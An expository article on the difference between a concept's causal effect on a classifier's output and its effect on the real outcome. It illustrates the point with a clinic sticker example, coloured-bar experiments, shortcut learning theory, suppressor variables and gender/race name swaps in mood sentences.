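# A concept's effect on a classifier versus its effect on the world

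## A concept's effect on a classifier and its effect on the world

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, a medical file or a job application, and returns either a label or a probability for each possible label. Most classifiers now learn from labelled examples, and the result is usually a large set of numbers from which nobody can tell why a particular input got a particular output. Much of the research on explaining classifiers therefore uses concepts, which are properties that people can name, such as a patient's sex, the colour of an object or the quality of a restaurant's food. A concept shapes the input but is not any single pixel or word in it.

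A concept's effect on a classifier's output can differ in size, and even in sign, from its effect on the real outcome that the classifier tries to predict. For example, a hospital with a program that estimates the risk of heart disease may want to know how much a patient's sex changes the estimate, and also how much sex affects the actual risk. People confuse these two effects. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that this is partly because talk of the "reasons" or "decision factors" behind an output leads doctors and managers to mistake a fact about a program for a fact about patients. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) calls the distinction "crucial but easily overlooked" and lists earlier authors who have pointed it out.

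### Interventions and confounders

Both questions are about causes, and statisticians developed the vocabulary for such questions long before anyone applied it to classifiers. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with an online forum whose users can show a female or a male icon beside their posts. Posts with the female icon get fewer likes, and the causal question is whether the icon itself reduces the number of likes.

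Each post has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the number of likes it would get with the female icon, and Y(0) is the number it would get with the male icon. The difference Y(1) − Y(0) is the icon's effect on that post, and the mean of this difference over all posts is the average treatment effect, where the icon is the treatment. The average treatment effect is an estimand, meaning the quantity a study is designed to estimate, as distinct from the method used to estimate it.

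No post appears with both icons, so nobody can observe both of its outcomes. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Comparing posts that happen to have the female icon with posts that don't gives the association, E[Y | T=1] − E[Y | T=0], where E stands for an average, T for the icon, and the bar for "among cases with". This association can be very different from the icon's effect. Suppose the male icon is the default, only experienced users change it, and experienced users write posts that people like more. Experience is then a confounder, a common cause of the icon and the likes, and it makes the two correlate even if the icon has no effect.

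An intervention removes the confounder's influence on the icon. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, do(T=1) means that someone sets the icon to female from outside, whatever the user would have chosen. *Causal Concept Graph Models* (Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) describes this step on a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. The intervention fixes the variable at a constant and deletes every arrow that points into it, but keeps the arrows that lead out. A forum that flipped a coin for each post's icon would be doing this, since the user's experience would no longer affect which icon appears.

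Some concepts, such as a person's race, cannot be randomly assigned. Feder and colleagues report a dispute over whether it is legitimate to treat race as a variable that one could set at all. One proposal is to intervene on the things that signal race to an observer, such as names.

### The two definitions

Write X for the input, f for the classifier, f(X) for its output, Y for the real outcome, and C for a concept that is either present (1) or absent (0). The effect of the concept on the classifier, or model effect, is

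E[f(X) | do(C=1)] − E[f(X) | do(C=0)]

and its effect on the world, or world effect, is

E[Y | do(C=1)] − E[Y | do(C=0)].

To measure a concept's effect on a classifier or on the world, one changes the concept, holds fixed everything it does not cause, and averages the resulting difference in the classifier's output or the real-world outcome. If the effect on the classifier is not zero, the classifier relies on the concept.

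In the causal graph behind the two formulas, the classifier's output and the real outcome are on separate branches. Concepts cause the input, as when the objects in a street, the light and the camera angle together produce a photograph. The only arrow into the output comes from the input, so a concept can affect the output only through the input. The real outcome has its own causes, which may include concepts that also show in the input and others that don't. As long as nobody acts on the prediction, no arrow joins the output and the outcome in either direction. The classifier's only link to outcomes is its training, which fitted f to past inputs and outcomes.

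Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined the model effect to separate it from association, and the literature still uses their abbreviation. In their example, cars and bicycles often appear together in a set of photographs, with a correlation of 0.8, but a classifier has learned to recognise bicycles without relying on cars. Removing the cars from the bicycle pictures would hardly change its output for "bicycle". Many explanation tools would still give cars as an explanation of the label, because they pick up anything correlated with it. As a baseline, Goyal and colleagues also defined the purely associational quantity E[f(X) | C=1] − E[f(X) | C=0], which is the formula for the model effect without the "do".

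The CaCE is an average treatment effect in which the concept is the treatment and the classifier's output is the outcome. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, draw the same parallel for language models that classify texts. The world effect is the concept's ordinary average treatment effect on the real outcome. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, define this effect for each column of a data table and compare it with the usual scores of how much a column helps a prediction. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, define both effects on one set of restaurant reviews.

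### A red sticker

In a hypothetical clinic, half of the injured patients have a serious injury. A clerk puts a red sticker on the files of 90% of the patients with serious injuries and 10% of those with minor ones. The sticker does not affect anyone's care. After three months, 80% of the patients with serious injuries and 20% of those with minor ones are still off work.

Of 1,000 patients, 500 have a sticker on their file. Of these, 450 are serious cases, 360 of them still off work, and 50 are minor cases, 10 of them still off work, so the rate of absence is 370/500 = 0.74. The 500 patients without a sticker include 50 serious cases, 40 of them still off work, and 450 minor cases, 90 of them still off work, so their rate is 130/500 = 0.26. The association between sticker and absence is 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48.

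If all 1,000 files had stickers, the injuries would be the same, and 400 serious and 100 minor cases would be off work after three months, a rate of 0.50. The rate would also be 0.50 if no file had a sticker, so the world effect is 0. Severity is the confounder that produced the 0.48. A statistician who knows each patient's severity can remove its influence without changing any stickers, by comparing patients with equally severe injuries. With or without a sticker, the rate is 0.80 among serious cases and 0.20 among minor ones. If the records omit severity, the 0.48 remains, and ten times as many records would only make it more precise.

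We can train two classifiers to predict absence from work. The sticker model receives only the sticker, so its best possible output is 0.74 for a file with a sticker and 0.26 for a file without one. Adding a sticker to a file raises the output by 0.48, which is the sticker's model effect. The injury model receives only the injury and returns 0.80 or 0.20. Adding a sticker doesn't change its output, so the sticker's model effect here is 0.

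The association between the sticker and the prediction doesn't show which of the two models uses the sticker. The injury model also gives files with a sticker an average prediction of 0.74, because most of them are serious, and files without one 0.26, so the difference is 0.48 for both models. Now consider a model that has both the sticker and a crude reading of the injury, which is right 80% of the time and whose errors are unrelated to the stickers. If the model makes the best use of both, the sticker has a model effect of about 0.40. The sticker's world effect is 0 in all these cases. How much a classifier relies on the sticker thus depends on what other information it has. In experiments with coloured bars, Goyal and colleagues found some classifiers that used a similar cue and others that ignored it.

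In this clinic the sticker is a shortcut, which is a concept that a classifier relies on because it was correlated with the label in training, even though the correlation does not hold everywhere the classifier is used. The sticker model is right for 74% of patients and the injury model for 80%. If a new clerk hands out stickers at random, the sticker model's accuracy falls to 50%, while the injury model's stays at 80%.

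### When a concept has consequences of its own

The sticker is easy to change cleanly because it affects nothing else. Severity is harder because, in this clinic, it affects whether the file gets a sticker. Severity's world effect is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, which is also its model effect on the injury model. Its model effect on the sticker model depends on whether the sticker can change too. If the analyst rewrites the injury and leaves the sticker alone, the output does not change, so the effect is 0. If the analyst lets the clerk react to the new injury, the chance of a sticker rises from 10% to 90%, and the average output rises by 0.8 × 0.48, or about 0.38.

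Published work uses both procedures. Goyal and colleagues assume that one concept can be changed without changing the others, and they note that this fails when concepts are mutually exclusive. Toker and colleagues specify which concepts influence which, work out how the change affects the other concepts, and only then have a language model write the altered text. The model effect defined above follows the second procedure because it holds fixed only what the concept does not cause, so its value for severity and the sticker model is 0.38. Published CaCE values for the same classifier and concept can therefore differ even when they are all calculated correctly.

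The choice also determines what counts as a counterfactual pair, meaning two inputs that differ only in the concept and its consequences. Feder and colleagues mention the task of turning an American text into a British one. "Colors" has to become "colours", but whether "congress" should become "parliament" depends on whether the author's country influences what the text is about.

### Four combinations

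Each effect may be zero or not, which gives four cases. The clinic can supply them all.

| Model effect | World effect | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Not zero | Not zero | Severity, for the injury model: it keeps people off work, and the model uses it. |
| Not zero | Zero | The sticker, for the sticker model. |
| Zero | Not zero | Heavy manual work, which delays a return to work but appears nowhere in the file. |
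| Zero | Zero | The colour of the clerk's ink, for a model that receives only typed text. |

A concept can affect a classifier's output without affecting the outcome in the world. This is the most common source of confusion, and it is not always a defect. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) gives the example of wet ground, which helps to predict tomorrow's weather because it carries information about today's, but wetting the ground doesn't cause rain. Flaxman and colleagues add two patterns from their set of small causal graphs. A variable may be a result of the outcome, as a sick note is a result of absence from work, or it may be a joint result of the outcome and something else. Either kind of variable can be a good predictor, but changing it doesn't change the outcome.

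A classifier can also rely on a variable that has no association with the outcome. Afroogh and colleagues discuss these suppressor variables, which a model uses to clean up other variables. For example, when a kitchen scale drifts, its loaded reading is the true weight plus the drift, and its empty reading is the drift alone. A good model estimates the weight by subtracting the empty reading from the loaded one. The empty reading is unrelated to the weight of a bag of flour, but for a given loaded reading, each extra gram in the empty reading lowers the model's estimate by a gram, and a model that ignored it would be worse.

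When a model's input leaves out a cause, that cause can affect the outcome in the world without affecting the model's output. The same mismatch arises when an analysis holds too many variables fixed. In another graph by Flaxman and colleagues, a variable affects the outcome only through an intermediate step, and a predictor that already has the intermediate step gives the original variable almost no importance. Changing that variable would change the outcome a great deal, and it would also change the predictor's output if the procedure let the intermediate step change in response.

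The two effects can differ even when neither is zero. Plečko (2026), in *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, measured both for race and monthly marijuana use. In a 2023 United States government survey, belonging to a minority (African-American or Hispanic) lowered the probability of use by 3.8 percentage points (±1.8), holding sex, age, education and income fixed. To measure the effect in the language model Gemma 3 27B, Plečko gave it a person's race, sex and age and had it write a short story that mentioned the person's education, income and marijuana habits. Another language model then extracted these details. Among the fictional people, with the same variables fixed, belonging to a minority raised the probability of use by 4.3 points (±2.9).

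A language model is a looser case than a classifier with one fixed output, but its version of an effect disagrees with the real data often enough to matter. Plečko ran ten language models on three national surveys, covering marijuana, diabetes and income. Depending on the model, between 7% and 44% of the effects that put the minority or women at a disadvantage in the real data had the opposite sign in the model's version. These figures assume that the list of variables leaves out no confounder.

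### Why the model effect is easier to measure

The fundamental problem of causal inference is much milder for a classifier. A patient goes through the three months only once, with a sticker or without, but a researcher can run a file through the classifier twice and compare the outputs. As Feder and colleagues put it, the causal system under study is the predictor itself, so a researcher can often compute the outcome that would otherwise be unobserved. Goyal and colleagues draw the arrow from image to output thicker than the others in their graph because it is the only mechanism there that the researcher can access directly.

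Producing the edited input remains difficult. A sticker is easy to remove, but measuring the effect of a doctor's sex on a photograph classifier would ideally mean replacing every male doctor with a woman in the same clothes and position. Goyal and colleagues approximated such edits with a generative model, a network that learns to produce images with given properties. They warned that the model may learn the confounding they wanted to remove and add a car when asked for a bicycle. A flawed pair of original and edited inputs gives a flawed estimate of the model effect, but a person can at least inspect the pictures or texts for flaws.

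Estimating a concept's effect on the world requires an experiment or assumptions, of which Feder and colleagues list three. First, nothing unmeasured may influence both the treatment and the outcome. Second, every kind of case must have had some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated. If the clerk had put a sticker on every serious file, there would be no serious files without stickers to compare them with. Third, the treatment must come in a single version. This assumption fails if red and blue icons on the forum have different effects and nobody recorded the colour. Random assignment secures the first two but does not guarantee the third.

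Recent methods take less work but still depend on assumptions. Flaxman and colleagues trained a network on artificial tables with known effects, then had it estimate the effects in new tables from the data alone. Its estimates correlated with the true effects at 0.95 on tables with simple linear relations and at 0.74 on tables with hidden confounders. Plain correlation did worse in both settings, at 0.62 and 0.60 respectively. In linear systems with normally distributed noise, the data do not determine which variable causes which, and with more data the network's estimate settles on an average over the possibilities that its training made plausible.

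### Why it carries no information about the world

The formula for the model effect contains the classifier and the process that produces inputs, but not Y. Suppose the doctors in the clinic begin to notice the stickers and give those patients extra physiotherapy, so that they return to work sooner. The sticker then has a negative world effect. Until someone retrains the sticker model, it still returns 0.74 and 0.26, and its model effect remains +0.48, so querying it would not reveal the change.

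Dominici and colleagues make this point about whole chains of reasoning. A model might predict heart attacks well by inferring smoking from lung cancer and then a heart attack from smoking, although smoking actually causes the cancer. Someone who understood that model perfectly would know how it makes its predictions but would have learned nothing reliable about how the disease develops. In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) treat the change in a prediction after a feature changes as an association, which shows a direct cause only under certain conditions. The asthma and pneumonia case discussed later depends on those conditions.

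Whether to measure a concept's effect on the classifier or its effect on the world depends on the decision. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compared two ways of dividing the credit for a prediction among its features. The first gives credit only to features that the model uses, while the second also gives credit to features correlated with them. For a bank customer who has been refused a loan, the effect on the model matters because the model made the decision. On real data from a lending site, changing the features that the model used most lowered an applicant's predicted risk of default far more than changing the features that the second method ranked highest.

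A biologist looking for genes that determine whether a drug works isn't interested in the particular model. Chen and colleagues took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and found that spreading credit among correlated genes recovered more of the 40. This is a good way to choose genes to test in the laboratory. But the credit reflects association, so a gene that is only correlated with a causal one gets credit too, and biologists need laboratory experiments to measure a gene's effect on the world.

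## Coloured bars: how a classifier comes to use a feature that does not affect the label

Goyal and colleagues first tested the model effect on pictures simple enough for them to compute it exactly. Each picture contains one red or green bar, either horizontal or vertical, and the label is the bar's orientation. Changing a bar's colour does not change its orientation, so the world effect of colour on the label is zero.

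A small network was trained on each of several training sets in which colour was correlated with orientation to different degrees. For every test picture, a second picture was drawn with the same bar in the same place and of the same width, but in the other colour. The model effect of colour is the average difference between the network's outputs for the two pictures in each pair.

They compared it with two other scores. One is the association between colour and prediction, and the other is TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) explain in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*. TCAV finds the direction in a network's internal activations that best separates examples with the concept from examples without it. It then gives the share of a class's pictures whose score for that class would rise after a tiny step in that direction.

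| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | Model effect | Association with prediction | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |

In a separate run, 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical bars were red. With enough training data, the network made the same prediction for both pictures in a pair, so the model effect was zero, yet the TCAV score was 1.0.

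As with the two models in the clinic, the association in the first row can appear even if the network does not rely on colour. If the two orientations are equally common, a network that reads orientation perfectly and ignores colour will show an association of 0.20 at 60/40 and 0.98 at 99/1. The actual network at 99/1 showed an association of 1.00, and its output moved by 0.58 when the colour changed.

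TCAV counts the pictures whose class score would rise with the concept but does not measure how much it would rise, so a TCAV score of 1.0 can go with a negligible effect. Also, a direction that separates red pictures from green ones in a 90/10 set will probably separate horizontal bars from vertical ones. TCAV is more useful for deciding which of two concepts a network depends on. Yeh and colleagues report a study in which 50 people had to work out whether a network classified captioned pictures by the object or by the caption. Almost everyone got it right using TCAV scores, compared with 52% using maps that highlight important pixels.

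### Rooms and faces

In another experiment, Goyal and colleagues pasted a cut-out object into some photographs of bathrooms and showers, always at the same size and in the same spot, which again gave them exact pairs. In their last experiment, a network sorted photographs of celebrities into men and women, and the concept was blonde hair. Pasting an object into a photograph of a bathroom doesn't turn the room into a shower, and dyeing a person's hair doesn't change their sex, so both world effects are zero. The values for the celebrity photographs are approximations, because the researchers had to use another network, StarGAN, to change the hair colour.

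| Share with the concept (bathrooms/showers, or women/men) | Object: model effect | Object: association | Blonde hair: model effect | Blonde hair: association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 95% / 5% | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.694 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

The association is too high in every row, but the model effect is also substantial in most rows. In one run, 95% of the women and 5% of the men in the training images wore glasses. The trained network gave one test face with glasses a 0.88 probability of being a woman, which fell to 0.40 after a generative model removed the glasses.

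At 60/40 the bar network did not use colour, while the room network had a model effect of 0.13 for the pasted object. Goyal and colleagues chose bathrooms and showers because they were the two most easily confused room types in their data. When they used room types that are easy to tell apart, the network did not use the object and the model effect was zero. How much a classifier uses an irrelevant feature therefore seems to depend on how good its other evidence is.

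### When the real evidence is noisy

The clinic example shows why. Red stickers are on 90% of the serious files and 10% of the minor ones. Suppose the model that also has a crude reading of the injury gets that reading from a scan that is right 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to the stickers.

The best possible predictor combines the sticker and the scan by adding log-odds. The log-odds of a serious injury are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the injury is serious. They start at 0, because half the injuries are serious. A sticker adds ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, and the lack of one subtracts the same amount. A scan result of "serious" adds ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, and a result of "minor" subtracts 1.39. The sum determines p. Since 80% of serious cases and 20% of minor ones are still off work after three months, the predicted rate of absence is 0.2 + 0.6p.

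| Sticker | Scan | Log-odds | Probability of serious injury | Predicted absence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Serious | +3.58 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Yes | Minor | +0.81 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| No | Serious | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| No | Minor | −3.58 | 0.03 | 0.22 |

Adding a sticker raises the prediction by 0.40, whatever the scan shows. The effect would be 0.48 if the scan were no better than a coin toss, the same as for the model that has only the sticker. It would fall to 0.19 if the scan were right 95% of the time, to 0.05 at 99%, and to zero if the scan were perfect.

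The classifier relies on the sticker because a predictor that left it out would be less accurate on the clinic's own files, not because of a flaw in the training. The sticker's 2.20 is larger than the scan's 1.39, so if the clinic wants a yes or no, the best predictor follows the sticker every time and the scan only changes its confidence. This predictor is right for 74% of patients, compared with 68% for one that uses the scan alone. If a new clerk hands out stickers at random, its accuracy drops to 50%, while the scan-only predictor stays at 68%.

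For this reason Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, calculate how much the best possible classifier would rely on a shortcut and report only the network's reliance beyond that as bias.

### When the real evidence is clear

Noise can't explain why three of the four networks used colour. The bars' orientation is perfectly visible, so the best possible predictor ignores colour in all four training sets. The cause must be how networks learn from a limited number of examples.

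Part of the reason is that some features are easier to extract than others. Hermann and colleagues call this availability, and distinguish it from how well a feature predicts the label. They made pictures containing a circle and a square, set how well each shape's colour predicted the label, and varied the shapes' sizes. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied more on the larger shape when the two were equally predictive. When the ratio of availability was four to one, it did so even where the larger shape was the worse predictor. In their experiments on plain numbers, linear models had little bias towards the more available feature, a single nonlinear layer was enough to produce the bias, and deeper networks had more of it. Goyal and colleagues likewise found that a very deep network relied more on the colour of handwritten digits than a small one did.

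Networks pick up colour easily. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) found that colour accounted for about 25% of the pixel variation in a set of handwritten digits, where the task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9 and colour matched the label 90% of the time. The paper's explanation is that networks pick up the features with the most variance first.

Learning colour first does no lasting harm if the exceptions later correct the classifier, and whether they do depends on how many there are. *Don't blame Dataset Shift!* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem with a classifier that only multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Each example consisted of 300 numbers. The first was a shortcut, +10 or −10, whose sign matched the label 90% of the time. The second was the label itself, +1 or −1. The other 298 were random noise.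 A classifier could be perfect by using the second number alone.

After training on 1,000 examples, the classifier got all of them right. On test data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time, it scored below 40%, worse than guessing, and longer training did not help.

Many sets of weights fit such data, and training with the usual loss function moves towards the max-margin solution, the smallest weights that classify every example correctly by a set margin. A weight of 0.1 on the shortcut contributes as much as a weight of 1 on the true feature, so relying on the shortcut keeps the weights small for the 900 or so examples it fits. The shortcut gets the remaining 100 wrong, and the classifier corrects those by using the random noise in each one, which doesn't help with new cases. Puli and colleagues proved that if the exceptions are few enough, the noise has enough dimensions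 and the shortcut is large enough, the max-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the true feature.

The noise matters because, as Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) point out in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, the max-margin classifier ignores a two-valued shortcut if the data contain only that shortcut and the true feature. In their account, reliance on the shortcut has a geometric source and a statistical one. The geometric source is that memorising a few exceptions to the shortcut takes smaller weights than memorising a whole data set. The statistical source is that when one combination of features greatly outnumbers another, gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of weights during training) reduces the weight on the shortcut so slowly that some remains when training stops. Both could operate in the bars, since a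 network could use their varying positions and widths to memorise the exceptions.

The last row of the bar table fits this too. Half of the vertical bars in that row are red, so red is weak evidence that a bar is horizontal. But only 1% of the horizontal bars are green, and only one in every 51 green bars is horizontal. Rare exceptions for one colour seem to be enough for the classifier to use colour.

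Puli and colleagues concluded that the loss function was at fault, and designed losses that stop rewarding a network for pushing an example ever further onto the correct side. These reduced reliance on shortcuts in several image and language tasks. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, doubt that this is the whole cause. They analysed linear networks trained on examples that fall into clusters, with squared error as the loss. In the simplest case, where the directions to the cluster centres are at right angles, the weight on the direction of a cluster is

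πm / (σ² + πm²),

where π is the cluster's share of the examples, m is the distance of its centre from zero, and σ² is the spread within clusters. Take m = 1 and let the common clusters each hold 47.5% of the examples and the rare ones 2.5%. If the spread is 1, the weights are 0.32 and 0.024, so the common pattern counts for thirteen times as much. If the spread is 0.01 they are 0.98 and 0.71. The imbalance therefore depends on how scattered the data are, and Lim and colleagues show that it can survive a loss that controls the margin. The two results are compatible: a better loss function can reduce reliance on a shortcut without removing it.

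### How many exceptions are enough

In the bar experiments, a network with 10% exceptions ignored colour, while networks with 1% or 2% used it. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) found a similar theoretical contrast in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. In their data, the label depends on whether two binary inputs differ, which no linear rule can capture. A third input matches the label in all but a small fraction of cases. They proved that a two-layer network learns the third input first, and exponentially fast, and that this slows learning of the real rule.

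If the fraction of exceptions shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows, the network ends up right on nearly all the ordinary cases and wrong on nearly all the exceptions. This happens even when there are enough examples to learn the real rule without the third input present. If the fraction stays constant, simulations suggest that the network eventually learns the real rule as well. These results are preliminary and come from a very simple network, but the same thing happens with the bars.

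*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to estimate the turning point. It models training as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The description consists of a rule and the corrections needed where the rule doesn't settle the label. The length of the rule is fixed, but the total length of the corrections grows with the number of examples. A simple, imperfect rule therefore gives the shortest description of a small data set, while a complicated, accurate rule gives a shorter one once the data set is large enough.

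For the bars, a rule based on colour that is right 90% of the time leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty per label, and one that is right 99% of the time leaves 0.08. A rule based on orientation leaves none, but suppose it takes K more bits to describe. Counting both the rule and the remaining uncertainty, orientation then gives the shorter description after K/0.47 pictures in the first case and K/0.08 in the second, which is nearly six times as many. So a training set large enough to teach a network to ignore colour at 90/10 may be much too small at 99/1. This calculation is idealised, and real networks shift gradually from one feature to the other. Still, when Marty and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits and varied the difficulty and reliability of the features, the predicted and observed turning points had a correlation of 0.976.

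More data does not always fix this. Marty and colleagues also put a small watermark on each digit, using a different set of patterns for each source of pictures. The networks needed many examples to learn the patterns, but the patterns predicted the label better than the digit's shape did. The networks relied on shape most when they had a medium amount of data, and less once they had enough to learn the watermarks.

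*Complexity Matters* (2024) found that networks retain spurious features in their internal representations even after they have learned the real one well, and LaBonte and Muthukumar found that the two end up in separate groups of neurons. Finding colour inside a network is therefore weak evidence that colour affects its output. Networks can also come to rely on a spurious feature in earlier training on other data, before they see the task's labels.

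The same thing happens in systems that choose actions. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained a language model by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to answer factual questions with a web search and mathematical ones with a Python interpreter. The factual questions all came with a pair of formatting tags. When the researchers added the tags to a mathematical question, the model called the search tool, although the tags have no effect on which tool a question requires.

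### Features that carry no information about the label

Stickers, colours and tags all went with the label in training. Suppressor variables, like the empty reading of the drifting kitchen scale, don't, and a good classifier uses them anyway. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) described the problem for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Suppose that one sensor picks up the brain signal of interest, s, mixed with a disturbance d from the heartbeat, and a second sensor picks up only the heartbeat:

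x1 = s + d, x2 = d.

The best classifier computes x1 − x2 = s, so it gives the two sensors equally large weights, although the second contains nothing about the signal. In another example from Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, the best weight on the uninformative sensor is twice that on the informative one. The informative sensor has a correlation of 0.83 with the label and the other 0.04, while the best combination reaches 0.92. They warn that a surgeon who used such weights to locate a brain function could cut in the wrong place.

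Whether x2 has a model effect depends on what one changes. If someone edits the second sensor's reading up by one unit and leaves the first unchanged, the output falls by one unit. If the heartbeat becomes stronger by one unit, both readings rise and the output is (s + d + 1) − (d + 1) = s, as before. So the recorded number has a model effect of −1 per unit and the heartbeat has a model effect of zero, though neither affects s.

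Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give a medical version in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. Suppose a disease is associated with high blood pressure but not with age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model then corrects each reading for the patient's age. As an invented example, let normal pressure be 100 plus half the patient's age, and let the score be the excess over normal. A 40-year-old with a pressure of 130 scores 10, and so does a 70-year-old with 145. If an analyst changes the 40-year-old's recorded age to 70 and leaves the pressure at 130, the score drops to −5. If the patient instead ages to 70 and their pressure rises to 145 as a result, the score stays at 10.

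Age has no effect on this model under the definition of the model effect, which lets a concept's consequences change with it. Editing only the age field, however, gives a large effect. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues conclude that a high importance score for a protected attribute, such as sex or race, doesn't necessarily mean that the model uses it as evidence about the outcome. The model may be removing that attribute's influence from another variable.

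Most tools for explaining models don't distinguish a suppressor, which helps prediction without being related to the label, from a feature that is related to the label. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) calculated the results of several common methods on a two-sensor problem with a suppressor. Methods that use the model's weights, shuffle a feature's values or delete the feature all assigned importance to the suppressor. A method based on the covariance between each feature and the output assigned it none. An earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), found in simulations that many popular methods do badly when suppressors are present.

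Wilming and colleagues count the credit as a mistake because they hold that a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the label. That rule is reasonable for finding the causes or signs of a disease. But for predicting what would happen if a sensor failed, the credit is correct and the covariance method is misleading, because it gives a score of zero to a reading that changes the output one for one. With the bars, the covariance method would make the opposite error and give colour a high score in a network that ignored it.

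Removing a shortcut has different effects from removing a suppressor. Without the sticker, which is a shortcut, the clinic's predictor is somewhat worse on the old files but much better once the new clerk starts. The second sensor is a suppressor, and removing it makes the brain classifier worse wherever the heartbeat reaches the first sensor.

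## Names in mood sentences: gender and race effects where the labels ignore both

A text classifier usually starts from a language model trained on billions of words, so its output can depend on a person's gender or race even if nothing in its labelled examples connects them with the label. Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021) looked for this in *CausaLM*, using short sentences about how somebody feels. The classifier has to name the mood, and the label depends only on the emotion word. "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym" keeps its label if Sara becomes Dan, so gender and race both have a world effect of zero on the label.

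### Building the sentences

The starting point was the Equity Evaluation Corpus, 8,640 sentences that Svetlana Kiritchenko and Saif Mohammad compiled for *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (2018). Its eleven templates have gaps for a person and an emotion word. The names come from lists of male and female, African-American and European names. The emotion words come from four lists, for anger, sadness, fear and joy, and each sentence's label is the emotion its word was listed under.

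A network trained on such short sentences could memorise which word belongs to which list. Feder and colleagues therefore wrote longer ones from 42 templates, adding places, relatives and times of day. They included emotion words that fit more than one mood, and 13 filler sentences with no emotional content. For each mood, three of the fillers were five times as likely to appear as the other ten, so the network could also use the fillers to predict the mood. The final dataset had 33,738 sentences with a median length of 14 words, up from 6.

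They chose the names in three ways. In the balanced data the choice is random. In the "gentle" data, 90% of the joyful sentences have a female name, and so do half of the angry, sad and fearful ones. In the "aggressive" data, 90% of the joyful sentences and 10% of the others have a female name. The race versions follow the same pattern. As with the clinic's stickers, the correlation does not give the name a world effect on the label.

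Across all the moods, the correlation between gender and label is 0.001, 0.074 and 0.245 in the three versions. The last figure understates the link because only joy is associated with a particular gender. If the four moods were equally common, the correlation between a female name and joy would be about 0.76 in the aggressive data.

The templates make counterfactual pairs easy to produce. For gender, Feder and colleagues replaced the name with a random one from the other list and changed the pronouns. For race, they changed only the name, for example from Sara to Nia. The classifier was BERT, a language model that Google pre-trained on books and Wikipedia, with a final layer trained on the mood labels.

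The effect of a swap is the sum of the absolute changes in the moods' probabilities. If the probabilities of three moods go from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the effect is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6. The table gives the average over the test sentences. Half of each figure is the probability that moved between moods, so an effect of 0.210 means about a tenth of the probability moved on average.

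| Concept and data | Correlation with label | Model effect, signs dropped | Association with prediction | Gap in true-positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, balanced | 0.001 | 0.086 | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| Gender, gentle | 0.074 | 0.113 | 0.076 | 0.014 |
| Gender, aggressive | 0.245 | 0.210 | 0.057 | 0.003 |
| Race, balanced | 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.08 | 0.002 |
| Race, gentle | 0.069 | 0.027 | 0.044 | 0.012 |
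| Race, aggressive | 0.242 | 0.345 | 0.19 | 0.049 |

The gentle correlation changed the model effect little, but the aggressive one multiplied it by 2.4 for gender and by 25 for race. The ambiguous emotion words probably contributed, since a classifier relies more on a correlated clue when its real evidence is noisy. Feder and colleagues used a single random seed, so their confidence intervals reflect variation between sentences but not between training runs.

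### An effect that cannot average to zero

The model effect defined at the start keeps the sign of each difference, so a rise in one sentence can cancel a fall in another. *CausaLM* uses unsigned differences, which can't cancel. Suppose that changing a man to a woman raises the probability of joy by 0.04 in half the sentences and lowers it by 0.04 in the other half, with opposite changes in sadness. The signed average is zero, but the unsigned average, summed over joy and sadness, is 0.08, close to the 0.086 for gender in the balanced data.

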